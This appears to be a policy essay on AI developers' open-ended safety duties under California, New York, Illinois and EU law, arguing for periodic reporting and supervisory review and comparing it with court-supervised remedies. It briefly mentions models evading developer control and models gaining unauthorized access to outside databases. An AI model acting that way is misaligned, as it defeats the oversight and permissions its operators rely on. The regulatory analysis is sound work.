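# Periodic Reporting and Repeated Review of AI Developers under Open-Ended Safety Duties

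## What an open-ended safety duty is, and which laws place one on AI developers

An open-ended safety duty is a legal duty that sets a standard, such as "take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophic harm", without specifying in advance what actions meet it. A rule specifies the action, such as keeping a certain record for five years. Most safety law mixes the two. Between 2024 and 2026 the European Union, California, New York and Illinois all passed laws on the companies that build the most capable AI models, and each law leaves much of its content to be decided later. The laws differ in who decides it, which probably matters more than how vague the wording is.

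The duty in the example would be hard to apply to a company about to release a model that is good at biology. Its staff tested whether the model would help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, found that it helped a little, and added a filter that stops most such requests. The wording of the duty doesn't settle whether these steps were reasonable. It doesn't specify how many deaths make a harm catastrophic, or how likely the harm must be before the duty applies. It also leaves open whether the company should have brought in outside testers, waited three months for a better filter, or kept the model back, and how much money it may decline to spend. The company could pass if compared with the average competitor and fail if compared with the most careful one. A filter that was a sensible step in March may also be nearly useless by June, once users have found a way round it, and the duty presumably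 still applies in between. If nobody settles these questions beforehand, the company decides first and a court decides afterwards, quite possibly after the harm.

A rule would remove most of these questions. Lawmakers could require an outside laboratory to run four named tests before every release and forbid release above a named score, and an inspector could quickly check compliance. But lawmakers would have to know which four tests matter, even as the models change. The usual reason for preferring a standard is that the technology changes quickly. California's legislature described the frontier of AI technology as "rapidly evolving" in the findings of its 2025 act.

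Repeated review is one way to make a standard more specific while still letting it change. The party bound by the standard reports what it has done, a reviewer evaluates the report and sends back findings, and the party reports again on what it did about them. Some rounds start with a periodic report, due at fixed intervals whether or not anything has happened. Others start with an event trigger, an occurrence such as an accident or a new model that makes a report due outside the schedule.

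The AI laws work largely through a safety framework, the document in which a developer states how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models (the American statutes call it a "frontier AI framework"). A compliance review checks whether the developer does what its framework promises, while an adequacy review judges whether the framework is good enough. A developer that promises a week of testing and completes it passes a compliance review, even if a week is far too short for that model. A developer that promises three months and does two fails, though it may well be the safer company.

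### The state laws and the EU's Article 55

The three American laws share most of their text. California enacted Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and its duties have applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027 in the form Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Parts of the Illinois act take effect in January 2027, but its framework and audit duties start in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

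All three states use the same compute and revenue thresholds. A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million, together with its affiliates, in the preceding calendar year. Only large frontier developers must keep a safety framework. A well-funded laboratory with little revenue could therefore train a model far above the compute threshold and only have to publish a short transparency report at release, report serious incidents, and avoid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. SB 53, whose full text is in AGORA's archive of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update these definitions,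 but the department cannot change them itself.

The legislatures settled one question that the biology example left open. They defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

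*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as reproduced by Public.law, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" ten matters. These include the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the mitigations that follow, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and risks from the developer's internal use of its models.

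The section requires a developer to describe its "approaches". It does not oblige the developer to set its thresholds low, to show that its mitigations succeed, or to hold back a model that fails an assessment. A developer that wrote, under the heading on outside assessors, that it seldom uses any would arguably have described its approach. The statute does set a minimum by defining a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so the state's Attorney General could object to a document that contained no protocols. But this minimum is low, and the word "mitigate" in a definition is weak support for arguing that a particular safeguard falls short.

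SB 53 requires a developer to "implement" and "comply with" its own framework, so a company's voluntary promises become legal obligations once they are in the framework, and breaking them can bring a civil penalty. This is an unusual kind of open-ended duty, because the legislature left the content to the developer, and what the developer writes then works much like a rule it made for itself. The developer may also change the framework without anyone's approval. It must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, but the section sets no standard for the justification. A cautious lawyer might advise promising less, since the company could be penalized for breaking any extra promise.

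New York kept this design but tightened the wording. The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a framework that "describes in detail how the large frontier developer handles" the same ten matters. The words "in detail" give an official grounds to reject a page of generalities, but not clearly a long and precise account of weak safeguards. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services may adopt rules to implement the act and may consider further reporting and publication requirements, so the duty could become more specific over time. It is doubtful that the office could use its rulemaking power to set a minimum quality for frameworks, since the act contains no quality standard for such a rule to implement.

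The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed text of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* returns to California's verb, requiring the developer to describe how it "approaches" the ten matters. It also adds a yearly audit by an independent third party, who examines whether the developer has substantially complied with the section. This is a compliance review in the sense above. Davis Wright Tremaine's lawyers think the three states have together established "a de facto national compliance standard". That seems right, but the standard mostly requires developers to publish information and keep their promises.

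In the EU, the duty comes from Article 55 of the AI Act, which applies to providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model is presumed to belong in this class once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, and there is no revenue threshold. Systemic risk also covers a wider range of harms than the American laws do. It includes serious effects on public health, safety, security and fundamental rights, with no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage. Article 55 requires these providers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources", evaluate their models by state-of-the-art methods, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

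Here the duty applies to the risk itself, so a provider that fully followed its own framework but left a serious risk unaddressed would, on the plain wording, be in breach. The wording is also very open because it does not define how much a provider must reduce a risk to "mitigate" it. A provider that reduced a risk by a tenth could claim to have done so.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, offers providers one way to comply with Article 55. Signing is voluntary. Signatories to its Safety and Security chapter commit to adopting a state-of-the-art safety framework, setting criteria for when a systemic risk is acceptable, and going ahead with a model only if its risks meet those criteria. The chapter lists four risks that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss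 of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. In Europe too, developers first draft their own acceptance criteria, but the Commission, which enforces Article 55, can decide that the criteria are too lax. A provider that does not sign has to show the Commission some other adequate means of compliance.

| Law | Who owes the main duty | Operative words | Who decides what is good enough |
|---|---|---|---|
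| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with revenue above $500 million | "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" ten matters | The developer, within a thin definition of a framework |
| New York RAISE Act as amended, from January 2027 | As in California | Same verbs; the framework "describes in detail how the large frontier developer handles" the ten matters | The developer, subject to any rules that the state office adopts |
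| Illinois SB 315, framework duty from January 2028 | As in California | California's wording | The developer; an auditor checks compliance each year |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, applicable since August 2025 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (presumption above 10^25 operations) | "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources" | The provider first, then the Commission, with the Code of Practice as a guide |

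The last column matters most for repeated review. In the three states, writing a weak framework does not break the law, so a reviewer who finds one weak has little basis for faulting the developer. Judging whether a framework is adequate requires a standard outside the framework, and of the four laws only the European one clearly has such a standard.

### The stronger duties that California and New York dropped

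Legislators in both California and New York passed a duty of this stronger kind before settling for the present text. In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, an earlier bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, who also wrote SB 53. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers had to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, which meant, roughly, mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. They also had to write a safety protocol containing measures that would, if carried out, satisfy the duty of care, so an official or a judge could have found the protocol inadequate. The bill listed considerations for that judgement, including how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models.

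Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His main stated objection was that it chose which models to cover by their size and cost, without considering whether a system operated in a high-risk setting. He then consulted a group of experts, whose recommendations the legislature cites in SB 53. He signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. In his signing statement, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* quotes, he pointed to "the absence of a comprehensive federal framework".

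New York's history is more complicated because Governor Hochul signed the strong version of its law and then signed amendments that weakened it. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 required a large developer to "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm" before deploying a model, and prohibited deployment that would create such a risk. Like SB 1047, it combined the 10^26 threshold with $100 million in compute costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 after negotiating the amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amending act repealed the original article and replaced it with one close to California's. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency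 bill* attributes the change to technology industry pressure, which conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger guardrails.

Part of the old duty survives in the legislative findings of both statutes, where the legislatures declared that collective safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care in their development and deployment of frontier models". A court may use a finding to interpret an ambiguous section, but a finding alone imposes no obligation. Both acts also leave duties under other law in place, so ordinary negligence law, which imposes an open-ended duty of reasonable care, still applies to AI developers. Injured people enforce that duty in court after the injury.

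### The proposed British duty to prevent harm

Britain has no statute on frontier AI, and its AI Security Institute tests models with the developers' voluntary cooperation. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, proposed changing this. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists five interlocking approaches that may all be necessary: "a statutory duty requiring AI developers to prevent harm", targeted legislation on known risks, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models to do harm, and an international convention.

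The one-line version of the proposed duty omits the word "reasonable". Read literally, it would be stricter than SB 1047, and no company that sells a general-purpose tool to the public could be sure of meeting it. Any bill would presumably need a qualifier, and most of the argument would then be about that qualifier. The committee does not want to leave the standard wholly to developers or to judges. The first of the ten gaps it identifies in British arrangements is the lack of definitions of acceptable harm and of risk thresholds. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* summarises the committee's view: ministers would set the limits, the institute would supply evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce them. The MPs had heard evidence that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether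 they meet them, which is roughly what the American state laws allow.

A select committee's report is not binding. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* reports that the Prime Minister told MPs at the end of November that he wanted four safeguards: human control over AI systems, transparency and incident reporting by developers, independent assessment of how companies manage risk, and benefit to the public. He did not list a general duty on developers to prevent harm.

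### Whether federal law has displaced the state laws

In the United States, a federal statute can preempt state law, overriding it wherever the two conflict or Congress says so. California's SB 53 does not apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law", but as of early December 2026 nothing has triggered that clause. The federal attempts so far have been an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, "none of them a statute", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). On 2 December, Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) still described the states as acting without comprehensive federal legislation.

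Federal attempts to block state AI laws have persisted. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. Illinois passed its law anyway six months later (Levy 2026, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*). The Justice Department has since merged the task force into a larger body that coordinates its civil litigation on AI, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. No federal suit against the California, New York or Illinois law appears to have followed.

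Pressure has worked elsewhere without preemption. Colorado replaced its broader 2024 AI act in May 2026, before any court had ruled on suits by xAI and the Justice Department. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a Utah bill similar in scope to SB 53 cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable".

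Congress could still limit the state laws. A House draft of June 2026 would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", as quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, is narrower. Its section 9(b) would keep states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas (incident reports, outside audits and openness about risk), which together make up most of the three state laws. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would turn the clause into "floor preemption", under which more protective state laws survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts these events. Obernolte had not endorsed the changes, and Trahan may go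 ahead without him in a Congress where Democrats will hold both houses, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

A federal floor would raise the question of who decides whether a state law is "more protective", which is especially difficult for open-ended duties. Rules are often easy to compare, since a 72-hour deadline is stricter than a 15-day one. Ranking New York's demand for detail against Illinois's yearly audit is much harder, because the developer chooses the substance in both states. A state that brought back a bare duty of reasonable care could claim to protect its residents better than either, and a developer could reply that nobody can tell until a court has applied the duty.

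## Arguments for and against repeated review of a vague duty

Someone has to decide whether the company with the biology model took reasonable care. A court can decide after harm has happened, or a regulator can write rules in advance. A regulator can also review what the company did, tell it what was missing, and review it again a few months later. The choice affects who finds out what good practice is, how soon, and who bears the burden of finding out.

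Leaving courts to interpret a vague duty costs little until something goes wrong. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Going without one was common practice, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost without one. The judgment showed other tug owners that reasonable care included a radio, but it came only after a loss, and the parties to one lawsuit bore the expense. An AI case would probably run for years, over a model that its developer had long since replaced, and if the parties settled, other developers might learn nothing from it.

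A regulator that writes specific rules works out in advance what companies must do, largely at public expense, and companies only have to read the rules. But an inspector who later checks that a company ran the four tests named in the rules won't find out that it needed a fifth.

Under repeated review, the company pays to gather and explain its evidence, and taxpayers or the industry, through a levy, pay for officials to read it. Officials learn about the conduct while it is still going on, and because they review several companies at once, they can tell one developer that its filter is weaker than others they have seen. The public learns only what the company or the regulator publishes.

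### Fixing the content before or after conduct

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), the best-known analysis of this choice, distinguishes rules from standards by when they get their content. A rule gets it before anyone acts, and a standard gets it afterwards, when a judge or official applies it to what somebody did. Rules cost more to make because the lawmaker has to investigate first. Standards cost more to use because everyone bound by one, and whoever applies it later, has to work out what it requires. People are also more likely to behave as the law intends when they can cheaply find out what it demands.

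A rule recovers its cost through repeated use. Let R be the cost of investigating and writing the rule, s the saving each time it replaces a case-by-case judgement, n the number of such judgements a year, and T the number of years before the rule goes out of date. Roughly, the rule is worth writing when n × T × s is greater than R. For speed limits, n is enormous. For frontier AI, suppose that five developers each release four major models a year, so n is 20, and that writing a good rule on biological testing costs as much as 30 individual judgements. The rule then has to stay useful for a year and a half to recover its cost. If good practice changes every six months, it covers only ten decisions and costs more than it saves. These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out the harm an obsolete rule does while companies still follow it, but the example illustrates why having few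 developers and fast change both weaken the case for detailed rules.

The same reasoning counts against leaving a bare standard in place. If five companies separately work out what care requires, they pay for the same investigation five times and may reach five different answers. A reviewer can share one company's findings with the other four, as far as confidentiality allows.

Repeated review combines features of both categories in Kaplow's distinction between rules, whose content is set before companies act, and standards, whose content is set afterward. A finding about the model a company released in spring comes too late for that model, but it gives the company advance notice for the one due in autumn. The company therefore gets some of the certainty of a rule without the regulator having to write one for the whole industry. It gets more certainty the more closely the autumn model resembles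 the spring one. If the new model can do something that no earlier model could, the old finding may be little help.

Some AI safety requirements, such as the deadline for reporting an accident or the period for keeping test records, can stay the same for years, and a legislature gains nothing by leaving them vague.

### Starting with principles and moving to rules

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose regulating developers in stages. Policymakers would first require developers to follow high-level principles, such as reducing risks from their systems "to an acceptable level". Regulators and independent third parties would closely monitor how developers apply these principles, while governments urgently build up their own expertise. As best practices emerge, the regime would shift towards rules.

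Schuett and colleagues envisage intensive oversight. Regulators would have the power to demand information and correct practices that violate the principles. A developer might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the system is safe enough, before each deployment. Some officials might work permanently in developers' offices. After considering nine safety practices one at a time, Schuett and colleagues concluded that most requirements should stay fairly abstract for now. On misuse, for instance, they would set an objective, such as a certain level of resistance to users' attempts to get round a model's restrictions, and let the developer choose the method. They would make some things rules straight away, including the categories of information that developers must report about their models.

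The proposal rests on seven assumptions, and its proponents say that a more rule-heavy approach might be better if any of them fails. Two are that AI's risks are poorly understood and changing, and that many safety practices are immature. Three are that the companies are best placed to invent better practices, have incentives that diverge from the public interest, and can cope with regulatory uncertainty. The last two are that regulators lack expertise and information, but can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules. The proponents would favour rules if adequate measures already existed and policymakers could describe them, if others such as academics could innovate on safety as well as the companies can, and if legal certainty were a key aim.

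Most of these assumptions still look reasonable. The most important is that judging is easier than prescribing. Seeing that a filter failed is surely easier than designing a good one. But deciding that a safety case is sufficient is much harder than spotting a plainly bad one, and a reviewer without an agreed standard may only be able to spot the bad ones. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that bad incentives aren't clearly a reason to prefer principles to rules. A company that cuts corners might abuse the freedom a principle gives it, or it might follow the letter of a rule and ignore its purpose.

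The proposal also has no trigger for the move to rules, so the principles could stay vague indefinitely. By contrast, American nuclear regulation started with concrete rules written by in-house experts and loosened them later. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a plan for a federal regime from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes one way to make the move. The regulator would set standards using industry practice, government analysis and independent research, and private verifiers' findings from each cycle would inform the next cycle's standards. Standards could never fall below a level already set, which would stop a regulator from quietly relaxing them but might also make a useless requirement hard to remove. If the current standards were inadequate for a threat, the government could use an emergency power, subject to prompt court review.

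### When supervision is necessary

Peter Wills argues in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* that supervision needs its own justification because it gives officials a lot of discretion. He defines supervision as standing oversight by officials who have access to non-public information and freedom in how they respond. He would allow it only when no other approach to regulation can achieve the aim, the aim matters more than the risks of that discretion, and supervision can achieve the aim. He claims that frontier AI meets these conditions.

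Wills's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* describes a statute that would prohibit certain activities, such as training a model above a compute threshold, unless the developer submitted to supervision. Supervisors would start by collecting regular reports on activities, safety measures and test results. At first they might only share good practices among developers. If they later found serious risks, they could delay a release, order changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

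The claim that nothing else would work is the hardest to establish. Rules go out of date and courts act late, but a legislature could combine published frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection and liability. California's version has applied for less than a year, which is too short to show that it fails. Wills can fairly reply that nobody should wait to observe some of these harms before acting. The forum essay *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, which builds on his work, adds that the most serious risks may arise while a company uses an unreleased model for its own research. Reviews timed to product launches would miss them.

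Whether the aim outweighs the danger depends partly on how likely catastrophe is, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) notes that experts disagree considerably about that. It also depends on how much power the officials have, which the necessity test can obscure. Wills lists among the dangers arbitrary decisions, a growing scope, the blocking of useful products, and hackers targeting whatever supervisors know. A reviewer who can only ask questions and send back findings can do little harm apart from leaking secrets, but one who can stop a release could cost a company a fortune by mistake. Justifying the first kind of power therefore takes much weaker evidence than justifying the second, and a legislature could grant them at different times.

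The small number of companies would make supervision easier. The forum essay counts three to six American companies at the frontier, against 54 nuclear power plants and eight bank holding companies under the fullest form of Federal Reserve supervision. But banking and nuclear power have widely agreed measures of risk, and AI has none. The essay fairly treats this as a reason to prefer flexible supervision to fixed rules, though it is also a reason to doubt the results, because without such measures outsiders cannot easily tell whether officials are using their discretion well. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raises a related problem with a federal framework that OpenAI proposed. The framework reads as a list of obligations, but the institute describes it as a sequence in which evaluations, comparable reports and outside audits depend on unstated prerequisites.

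On balance, frontier AI seems to meet Wills's test for giving regulators powers to demand and examine information. The case for a power to block releases is weaker, at least until regulators have staff who could use it competently.

### Reports as evidence for later law

Another argument for review is that lawmakers learn from the reports about the technology they will have to regulate next. This argument holds even if no finding ever changes what a company does.

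*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) came from experts whom Governor Newsom consulted after he vetoed SB 1047. It backed no particular bill, but it recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". Companies would publish information about their systems under clear standards, and independent evaluators, protected whistleblowers and reports of harmful events would provide checks on that information. The report also recommended "evidence-generating policy", on the grounds that the science behind AI is immature and a rigorous science of evaluation doesn't yet exist.

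Seventeen months later, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, made the argument more sharply. Lawmakers face an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early risks entrenching ineffective policies and waiting leaves society exposed. SB 53 eases the dilemma by letting companies design their own risk practices while requiring them to disclose the evidence behind them, which government bodies can then check. Singer was a lead writer of both reports, so the second develops the idea more than it independently confirms it. It does add that, since the first report, models have found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. This makes cyber risk much less hypothetical, though it shows little about biological weapons.

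Other work reaches similar conclusions for different reasons. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) argues that safety reports would let policymakers design better-targeted regulation. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, recommend reporting and information-gathering powers as a way to build government capacity without large barriers to innovation. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, argues more broadly that law should create both rules and the institutions that generate them, such as a registration regime for frontier models.

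This is probably the strongest argument for some kind of periodic report, because its burden is modest and it doesn't assume that regulators already know what good practice looks like. But the evidence has to be usable, and if each developer chooses its own thresholds and tests, a legislator may not be able to tell from ten reports which company is safer. Companies also select what they disclose, and in California the "trust" half of "trust but verify" is more developed than the "verify" half. Singer and colleagues themselves want the state to strengthen its evaluation ecosystem and ensure that government gets enough information about serious incidents. Bommasani and colleagues also warn that early design choices create lasting path dependence, and a poor reporting format could easily be one of those choices.

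### Objections and replies

Repeated review creates uncertainty, because a company can't be sure what the reviewer will want next time. Schuett and colleagues reply that the handful of frontier developers are rich enough to cope, which is true but doesn't help much when a regulator delays a product. A better reply is that a vague duty without review is uncertain too. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* gives an example. OpenAI did not report an incident involving RubyGems, a public repository of software packages, to the EU's AI Office, and it hasn't said whether it reported a breach in Australia. Unclear wording about which incidents count may be part of the reason. One published answer from the office on a doubtful case would settle the point for every provider. Review reduces uncertainty this way only if reviewers give reasons and stick to them,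 and the discretion that Wills defends doesn't guarantee that.

Writing reports takes time from people who would otherwise be testing models. Kierans and colleagues answer that aviation's heavy documentation requirements have enabled innovation by making liability clearer, though they give little measurement to support this. But they also report that before the Fukushima disaster, Japan's system of nuclear governance encouraged the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge, and serious safety problems persisted despite formal compliance. A reviewer can reduce the burden by asking for evidence that a company's own safety team already uses, as the forum essay suggests. The essay also warns that companies can easily optimise against predictable, structured reports, so it recommends unscheduled questions as well. If it is right, a standard quarterly form could be the worst option, taking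 up engineers' time while giving officials little information.

**Officials may come to share the firm's view.** The forum essay separates material capture, in which officials hope for a well-paid job at the company they oversee, from cultural capture, in which constant contact leads them to adopt its values. It concedes that supervision makes both worse than other kinds of regulation do, because supervisors have so much latitude. This objection is the hardest to answer. Rule-writers also depend on industry for information, but outsiders can read a lax rule and complain about it, whereas a lenient private finding may never become public. Publishing findings, or at least summaries, would help. Banking shows that the worry is real. Tarullo (2026) notes that two months after several American banks failed in 2023, Congress held a hearing on the failures titled "A Failure of Supervision".

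**Advantage to incumbents.** Large companies can afford compliance departments that small rivals can't. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose that the law cover large developers as companies, rather than particular models or uses. A start-up would then have no duties under the law until it became large. This deals with the cost of compliance, but if reviewers base their idea of good practice on the existing leaders, a newcomer that crosses the threshold will still face a standard built around its rivals' methods. Judging results wherever possible, and methods only where results are hard to observe, would reduce this disadvantage.

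**Tort law already reviews conduct under a vague duty.** Ball's (2025) draft federal statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, would have Congress declare that the tort tradition, which includes ordinary negligence law, is "better suited than static regulations or licensure" to a rapidly evolving technology. Winter and Bullock describe, without endorsing, the position of "permissionless innovation" advocates, who would have governments do little more than enforce existing law and support voluntary standards.

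The argument has merit because courts can act without a new agency and deal with harms that no legislature listed, and companies pay in proportion to the damage. Kierans and colleagues point out that American judges often look to customs and standards when they assess negligence, and that common practice is no defence when reasonable practice required more, as in the tug case. A voluntary guide such as the AI Risk Management Framework, published by the US standards agency NIST, could therefore carry legal weight without any statute.

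But liability works well only when a claimant can prove what went wrong and the company can pay. Kierans and colleagues argue that secrecy about safety measures and testing already makes it hard to establish liability. American law caps the nuclear industry's liability at the insurance available to it, and a meltdown could cost far more. An AI developer has no such cap, but it cannot pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit adds no further deterrence against harms above that amount, which include the worst outcomes.

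Ball did not rely on tort law alone either. His draft would require developers that spend at least $1 billion on AI research over three years to publish a safety framework, with thresholds, safeguards and criteria for halting training or deployment, which the Federal Trade Commission could enforce. It would also block states for three years from imposing several kinds of new obligation on developers, including disclosure mandates. He objects to static regulation and licensing, and repeated review need not involve either. A reviewer who decides one case at a time and learns from each works much like a common-law judge, but before anyone has been injured. Review and tort law can also support each other, because a record of the reviewer's findings and the company's responses is evidence that a court would otherwise lack.

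### A test for legislators

A legislator considering a particular safety duty could first try to specify an action that will still be right in two years. If that is possible, as it is for reporting deadlines or record-keeping, a rule is cheaper for everybody and review adds only paperwork. If it isn't, the legislator could then ask whether victims could prove their case and whether the company could afford to compensate them. If both are likely, as with most faulty consumer products, liability alone may be enough.

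Repeated review is worthwhile where neither condition holds, provided that the companies are few and will face much the same decision again soon. With hundreds of small firms, the information is too expensive to collect, and if each firm makes the decision only once, what the reviewer learns is of no further use. In either case, even an imperfect rule would probably work better than review.

The biology filter meets this test. Its best design changes within months, the possible harm exceeds what a company could pay, and a handful of developers face the question with every major release. The remaining question is whether the government can hire people who can tell a good safety argument from a bad one. If it can't yet, the legislature should still require the reports, because officials will learn from them, but it should wait before giving anyone the power to block a release.

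## How public bodies are reviewed under open-ended duties

Courts were subjecting public bodies to repeated reporting and review decades before anyone proposed it for AI developers. A law or constitution often gives a government department an aim, such as humane prisons or access to housing, and leaves the means to the department. A judge who finds that the department has fallen short can't just order the result, because there may be many acceptable ways to reach it and most of them cost money that the judge doesn't control. American courts developed a remedy based on reporting and review in the school desegregation cases that followed *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), and later used it on prisons and mental hospitals. American lawyers call it a structural injunction, and South African lawyers call it a structural interdict.

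The court finds that a public body has breached its duty, names the aim the body has missed, and sets a date by which the body must write its own plan. The body reports on its progress at intervals, often under oath, and the people who brought the case can comment on each report. In a long or technical case, the court may appoint a monitor, usually called a special master in American courts, to visit the institution and check the body's account against other evidence. If the plan isn't working, the body revises it, or the court limits the body's choices by setting a deadline or a numerical target. Supervision ends when the body complies and seems likely to go on complying. A higher tier of government can supervise a lower one in the same way, but it threatens to withhold money instead of using contempt of court.

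### Housing in South Africa

Section 26 of South Africa's constitution requires the state to take "reasonable legislative and other measures, within its available resources" to achieve everyone's right of access to adequate housing over time. In September 1998, 390 adults and 510 children who were tired of waiting for government houses moved onto private land outside Cape Town. Bulldozers cleared them off in May 1999, and they camped on a sports field and went to court. New Frame's *Irene Grootboom's unbuilt house* (2020) tells the story of the woman the case is named after.

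The Cape High Court used the structural model. It declared that the children, with their parents, were entitled to shelter. It gave the government three months to report under oath on what it had done, and the community a further month to comment. On 4 October 2000 the Constitutional Court set this order aside. Justice Zak Yacoob, writing for all the judges, held that the state's housing programme was unreasonable because it made no provision for people in desperate need. But he held that a court would not ask "whether other more desirable or favourable measures could have been adopted", and he replaced the reporting order with a declaration of what section 26 requires. He noted that the Human Rights Commission, an independent state body, would monitor compliance and report "if necessary", but the order did not mention the commission or set a deadline.

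Pillay's *Implementation of Grootboom* describes what happened after the judgment. The province and the municipality disagreed until June 2001 about which of them had to act. They then planned permanent housing for the surrounding neighbourhood, although the judgment had called for short-term relief for anyone in a crisis. The commission reported this mistake to the Court in November 2001, but the Court did not respond publicly. By January 2002 only four of the nine provinces had adopted programmes to release land quickly, and the national government did not introduce its emergency housing programme until 2004.

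Two weeks before the main judgment, the Court made a smaller order in the same case that did require a report. It ordered the province and the municipality to provide the basic services they had promised the community and to report back by 6 November. Both sent letters confirming that they had complied. When Pillay inspected the site in October 2001, eight of the twenty toilets were broken, the other twelve served 2,800 people and their neighbours, and nobody was collecting the rubbish. The order got the toilets built, but requiring a single report, which nobody checked, was not enough to keep them working.

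Pillay blames the lack of a time frame for the slow response, and concludes that the commission is useful as a monitor only if the court keeps control of the case and requires the commission to report back. That seems right but incomplete, since land and money were also short and a supervised government might have been slow too. The judgment did lead most municipalities to add a "Grootboom allocation" to their budgets, according to ESCR-Net's *Government of the Republic of South Africa & Ors v Grootboom*, a case summary by a network of human rights groups. Irene Grootboom died in a shack in 2008, but most of the other claimants had state houses by 2011. Yacoob told New Frame that the Court had assumed the government would act in good faith, and that corruption and indifference had defeated the judgment. His explanation supports supervision, because a court that can rely on good faith has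 little need of reports. The Constitutional Court later ordered regular reports in the 2017 Black Sash case on welfare payments.

### "Reasonable efforts" in American child welfare

Congress used a similar phrase in the Adoption Assistance and Child Welfare Act of 1980. A state could claim federal money for foster care if its approved plan provided that "reasonable efforts will be made" to keep children out of care and to reunite them with their families. Children in Illinois sued, claiming that the state made no such efforts. The trial judge ordered the child welfare department to assign caseworkers within three days. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the judge thought this realistic partly because the department had said such a deadline was not "overly burdensome".

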